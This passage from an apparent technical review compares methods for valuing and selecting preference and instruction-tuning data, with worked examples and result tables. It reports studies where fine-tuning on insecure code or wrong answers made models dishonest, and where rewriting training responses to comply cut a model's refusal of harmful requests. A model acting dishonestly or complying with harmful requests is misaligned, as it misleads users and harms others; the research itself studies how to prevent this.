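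Training on the lowest third raised the test loss and pushed the average gap between chosen and rejected scores below zero. Training on the middle third improved both. With the highest third, the test loss fell at first and then rose, while the average score gap kept growing. The loss and the average gap can rise together when a few pairs get very large gaps while the gaps for the rest shrink. For example, two pairs with gaps of 1 have an average loss of 0.313. If the gaps become 5 and −1, the average gap doubles, but the average loss rises to 0.660.

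The researchers therefore propose a truncated influence function, which keeps a pair only if its influence lies between two cut-offs. Computing influence for the 5,000 pairs took almost ten hours with Llama-3.2-1B, so they replaced it with two scores that need no gradients. One is LossDiff, the drop in a pair's loss from the current model to one tuned on the validation pairs. If that tuning were a single small step of size $\eta$ down the gradient of the validation loss $L_{\text{val}}$, then

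$$\text{LossDiff} = \ell(\theta) - \ell\bigl(\theta - \eta\nabla L_{\text{val}}\bigr) \approx \eta\,\nabla L_{\text{val}}^\top \nabla \ell,$$

which is the same dot product, multiplied by $\eta$. The other score, the implicit reward margin (IRM), is simply the score gap $s_1 - s_2$, which determines the pair's residual. Keeping middling values of IRM drops the pairs that the model already orders with confidence and those where it confidently disagrees with the annotator.

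Computing both scores takes about five minutes instead of ten hours. With the small Qwen model after one epoch, the pairs in the middle range on both scores overlapped by 78% with those that truncated influence selected. Chance could account for much of this overlap, because if the larger of the two sets contained 60% of the data, a random choice would overlap with it by 60%.

The main experiments used five models with 410 million to 8 billion parameters and a version of UltraFeedback with one pair per prompt, so dropping a pair also dropped its prompt. A language model judged how often each tuned model's answers beat those of the same model before preference tuning. These are the win rates for Llama-3.1-8B with DPO on AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions:

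| Pairs used for training | Win rate |
|---|---|
| All | 78.4% |
| Random 64% | 75.9% |
| 64% selected by GPT-4's scores | 81.1% |
| 64% selected by an external reward model | 83.8% |
| 64% selected by LossDiff and IRM | 87.1% |
| The 36% that LossDiff and IRM dropped | 61.2% |

Training on the 52–64% of pairs selected by LossDiff and IRM raised the win rate by a relative 13.58%, or about nine percentage points, compared with training on all the data. These figures are averages over all five models, four benchmarks and two training methods.

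The researchers conclude that a pair that helps one model may harm another. The pairs they selected for different sizes of the Pythia model overlapped more than those they selected for different model families, but this only shows that their rule picks different pairs for different models. Training each model on the pairs selected for another would test the conclusion more directly. In the table, an external reward model that uses no information about Llama achieved more than half of the gain, so some of a pair's value is probably common to many models.

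### Which validation pairs should count most

The choice of target can matter as much as the choice of method. *PRISM* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses preference pairs to define the target, but it selects or removes instruction-tuning examples, each with one prompt and one response. Let $\pi$ be the model's probability of preferring the desired response in a target pair, adjusted for length. The usual validation loss, $-\log \pi$, gives the pair a weight of $1-\pi$ in the gradient, so pairs that the model gets wrong dominate. Lin and colleagues instead try to increase $-\log(1-\pi)$, which gives the pair a weight of $\pi$. A pair with $\pi = 0.9$ has a weight of 0.9 instead of 0.1.

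They reason that a little training data can strengthen an existing tendency in the model more easily than it can create a new one. They prove that these weights give a first-order gain at least as large as equal weights do. However, they measure the gain by the same target, $-\log(1-\pi)$, so the proof doesn't show that this target is the right one.

In one experiment, researchers selected 5% of about 270,000 examples and fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on them. On a test of question answering in many languages, the model gave exactly the right answer 38.9% of the time, compared with 31.4% for a random selection and 34.2% for LESS, an influence method that weights all target examples equally. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, it scored 45.4%, slightly below the random selection's 45.7%.

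The researchers also tested whether deleting harmful training examples could make models more honest. Fine-tuning on insecure code or on wrong answers about maths and medicine can make a model dishonest in unrelated conversations. They mixed such examples with sound ones in 20 combinations of model, topic and proportion, deleted the examples that each method ranked as most harmful, and retrained. On average, the models were dishonest in 57.2% of tests without deletion, 56.9% after random deletion, 57.2% with LESS and 53.1% with PRISM. Each setting had only one run, but the averages suggest that deletion by influence can be no better than random with one set of target weights (LESS) and somewhat better with another (PRISM).

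### Valuing whole sources

Someone who buys preference data, or wants to know which supplier caused a problem, needs values for whole sources. In *Shapley-Based Data Valuation for LLM Alignment via Sequential Preference Optimization*, Tamine, Sakhi and colleagues (2025) compute a Shapley value for each source. With nine sources there are 511 combinations, and each would normally require its own training run.

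They avoid this by training on one source after another, each time using the latest model as the new reference. DPO and related methods depend only on the log-ratio to the reference. If every stage reaches its exact optimum, each source therefore changes the relative log-probabilities of two responses by a fixed amount, whatever came before it. For a combination S of sources,

$$\log \pi_S(y\mid x) = \log \pi_0(y\mid x) + \sum_{i\in S}\bigl[\log \pi_i(y\mid x) - \log \pi_0(y\mid x)\bigr] + c_S(x),$$

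where $\pi_0$ is the starting model, $\pi_i$ is that model after training on source i alone, and $c_S(x)$ depends only on the prompt. Nine training runs are then enough.

Real training stops short of the optimum, so Tamine and colleagues checked the formula on four families of small models. They split UltraFeedback into nine sources by the origin of its prompts. For combinations of three, six and nine sources, they compared the predicted log-probability gaps between responses with the gaps in models they had trained in sequence. The error was at most twice the difference between two runs that differed only in random seed. They then used the formula to choose among fixed candidate responses and scored the choices with three reward models. Sources with a high value under one reward model tended to have a high value under the others. Most sources drawn from FLAN, a collection of older language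 tasks, added little.

These values describe training on the sources in sequence, which differs from training on a mixture of them. Suppose two sources each prefer response 1 to response 2 two thirds of the time. DPO on the mixture ends with a score gap of ln 2, which corresponds to a 2/3 probability of preferring response 1. DPO on one source and then the other adds ln 2 twice, which raises that probability to 4/5. A source that only repeats another would therefore seem to add something in the sequential calculation, but would add nothing for a developer who mixes the data.

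### Which response in a pair matters

Replacing one response in a pair with a better or worse one can separate the effects of the two responses, which deleting the pair cannot do. In *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) collected five responses to each prompt, ranked them with a reward model, and built pairs from different ranks. They then used DPO to train a version of Llama-3.1-8B already trained to follow instructions. They changed one response in every pair, across all 41,633 prompts from UltraFeedback. The table gives the length-adjusted AlpacaEval scores. The model scored 12.7 before DPO.

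| Rank of the response that varies | Chosen response varies, rejected is the worst | Rejected response varies, chosen is the best |
|---|---|---|
| Best | 36.5 | – |
| High | 30.9 | 33.6 |
| Medium | 26.7 | 34.2 |
| Low | 25.8 | 34.5 |
| Worst | – | 36.5 |

Changing the chosen response moved the score by up to 10.7 points, compared with at most 2.9 for the rejected one. Better chosen responses also widen the quality gap within a pair, so Pan and colleagues tested the two factors separately. Better chosen responses raised the score by 7.1 to 8.7 points when the gap stayed roughly constant, while a wider gap raised it by only 0.8 to 1.4 points when the chosen responses stayed the same.

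As the rejected response got worse, the AlpacaEval score rose at every step on UltraFeedback, and so did the scores on two of the other four benchmarks. The paper reports that the score has no steady trend, but this is true only of its smaller dataset, Open Assistant 2. The effect of the rejected response appears to be small but real.

To explain the difference, Pan and colleagues derive the policy that minimises the DPO loss when chosen and rejected responses are drawn independently from distributions $\pi_w$ and $\pi_l$:

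$$\pi(y\mid x) \propto \left(\frac{\pi_w(y\mid x)}{\pi_l(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x).$$

One argument is that two sets of rejected responses can lead to similar policies if they differ only in kinds of response that annotators rarely choose. But the formula treats the chosen and rejected distributions symmetrically, so doubling a response's frequency among the rejected responses has the same effect as halving it among the chosen ones. The advantage of higher-quality chosen responses therefore comes from what the available responses contain, and chosen responses don't always matter more.

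Training the model only to imitate the chosen responses, with the rejected ones discarded, raised its score from the original 12.7 to 35.8. Keeping the same chosen responses and generating rejected ones from the model during training raised it to 37.6. Most of the improvement therefore required no comparison between responses, which an influence estimate based on deletion would miss.

### Rewriting a response instead of removing it

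*From Reweighting to Rewriting* compares the effects of deleting influential examples, counting the same examples twice, and rewriting their responses. The examples again come from instruction tuning, not preference data. The researchers used EK-FAC to compute each example's influence on the probability of suitable refusals to 300 questions with no reliable answer, such as when AI will take over the world. They did this for four models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. They selected the 2.5% of examples that should most encourage such refusals and the 2.5% that should most discourage them, then retrained the models after each kind of change.

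Deleting or double-counting the selected examples had weak and inconsistent effects, sometimes in the wrong direction, and was not reliably better than doing the same to random examples. Rewriting the selected responses as refusals consistently made the models refuse more, and rewriting them as answers made the models refuse less. Both effects were larger than those of rewriting random examples.

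They repeated the experiment with harmful requests as the target. These are the results for OLMo 2 7B on HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests, where a higher score means safer behaviour and the unchanged training data gave 0.841:

| Change | Examples that should encourage refusal | Examples that should discourage it | Random examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete | 0.825 | 0.825 | 0.806 |
| Count twice | 0.816 | 0.863 | 0.853 |
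| Rewrite to refuse | 0.859 | 0.838 | 0.844 |
| Rewrite to comply | 0.416 | 0.584 | 0.631 |

Counting the supposedly encouraging examples twice lowered the score, and counting the supposedly discouraging ones twice raised it. Both changes are the opposite of what influence predicts, but they are small enough to be noise. Rewriting responses to comply had by far the largest effect. Rewriting random examples produced half the drop that rewriting influential ones did, and almost as large an effect on another benchmark of harmful requests, so much of the effect comes from rewriting itself. Deleting an example only removes its effect on the model, whereas rewriting it also adds a new one, and hundreds of responses that all refuse, or all comply, move the model in the same direction.

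Rewriting the encouraging examples as refusals also made the model refuse too many harmless requests. Its score on a test of harmless requests that merely look harmful fell from 0.516 to 0.252. For preference data, the nearest equivalent would be to rewrite the chosen response, which is also the one that mattered more in Pan and colleagues' experiment.

### Two votes at the top of a leaderboard

Deleting 2.5% of the training examples did little there, but *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* reports that removing two votes, 0.003% of the total, changed which chatbot ranked first on the Chatbot Arena leaderboard. Each vote is one person's judgment of a pair of responses. The votes evaluate finished chatbots and do not train them, so this finding does not mean that two labels could change a preference-tuned model.

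The leaderboard fits only one score per chatbot and ranks the chatbots by score, however small the differences. If one chatbot beats another by 501 votes to 499, removing three of its wins reverses their order while hardly changing either score. Removing votes from other matchups can also reverse the order of the top two chatbots, because every vote affects the fit.

Rankings from MT-bench, a smaller set of comparisons, were considerably more robust, probably because experts judged the responses and the prompts were carefully written. Rankings based on people's votes and those based on language models' votes were about equally fragile. Refitting confirmed every reported reversal, but the method can miss other reversals.

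In preference tuning, a handful of training pairs can determine whether a reward model scores response A above response B if the two scores are nearly tied. Those same pairs would barely affect the average loss over thousands of validation pairs.

### Why the results disagree

| Study | Item | Change | Influence compared with random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Min and colleagues | Pair | Human review of 100 labels | 47 wrong labels found, against 13 |
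| *Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning* | Pair | Delete 10% | Better, but with a gain over the full data that may be chance |
| *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment* | Pair | Keep the middling 64% | Win rate of 87.1%, against 75.9% |
| Lin and colleagues | Instruction-tuning example | Delete the most harmful | Dishonesty of 53.1%, against 56.9% |
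| *From Reweighting to Rewriting* | Instruction-tuning example | Delete or double-count 2.5% | No consistent advantage |
| *From Reweighting to Rewriting* | Instruction-tuning example | Rewrite 2.5% | Usually a larger effect |

Wrong labels in the validation set are one possible reason for weak results. Suppose a share $r$ of the validation labels is swapped at random, and the model gives the correct order of a pair a probability of $p$. The pair's expected gradient is then

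$$-(1-p-r)\,(g_1-g_2),$$

instead of $-(1-p)(g_1-g_2)$. For the held-out pair in the sky example, where p = 2/3, swapping 10% of labels weakens the gradient from −0.333 to −0.233, which would not change the order in which influence ranks the training items. Swapping 40% reverses it, to +0.067. Moderate noise should therefore do little harm as long as the model is unsure about most validation pairs, and severe noise should do a lot.

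In a test of LossDiff and IRM, researchers swapped 10% to 40% of the validation labels. Performance fell as the noise increased, but often stayed above that of training on all the data. The researchers attribute this to the middling pairs, which they think are less sensitive to noise. A simpler explanation may be that IRM doesn't use the validation set, so the noise didn't affect half of their rule. Noise can't explain why deletion failed in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, because that paper's researchers wrote the target refusals themselves.

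The truncated influence paper attributes the poor results of the highest-valued pairs to overfitting to the validation set. But its validation set had 3,000 pairs from the same dataset as the test pairs, so the average gradients of the two sets should have been similar. Redundancy among the highest-valued pairs seems at least as likely, and it was the problem when Heo and colleagues selected instruction examples by additive influence. Leaving out the curvature probably makes redundancy worse, since a plain dot product favours pairs that push the model in directions many other pairs already cover. A larger validation set should make the highest-valued pairs more useful if the problem is overfitting, while selecting high-valued pairs that differ from each other should work better if it is redundancy.

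The type of change explains more of the disagreement. Deleting a preference pair removes a gradient of $-(1-p)(g_1-g_2)$, where $p$ is the model's probability for the recorded order. Swapping the pair's label changes the loss from $-\log\sigma(s_1-s_2)$ to $-\log\sigma(s_2-s_1)$, a difference of exactly $s_1-s_2$, so the gradient changes by $g_1-g_2$ whatever the value of $p$. To first order, swapping a label therefore has $1/(1-p)$ times the effect of deleting the pair.

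For the pair where the annotator clicked the wrong button, p is 1/3, so swapping the label shifts $\theta$ by 1/5, while deleting the pair shifts it by 2/15. If the model has nearly memorised a wrong label and gives it a probability of 0.9, swapping has ten times the effect of deletion. A study that deletes such pairs could easily find no improvement, while one that corrects their labels finds a clear improvement. Swapping a correct label is amplified in the same way, so people should review the pairs before any labels are swapped.

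To separate the effect of which preference pairs are changed from the effect of how they are changed, an experiment would have to delete, relabel and rewrite the same influential pairs, do the same to random pairs, and run each condition with several random seeds. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* comes close to this design for instruction-tuning data, but none of the studies of preference pairs does.
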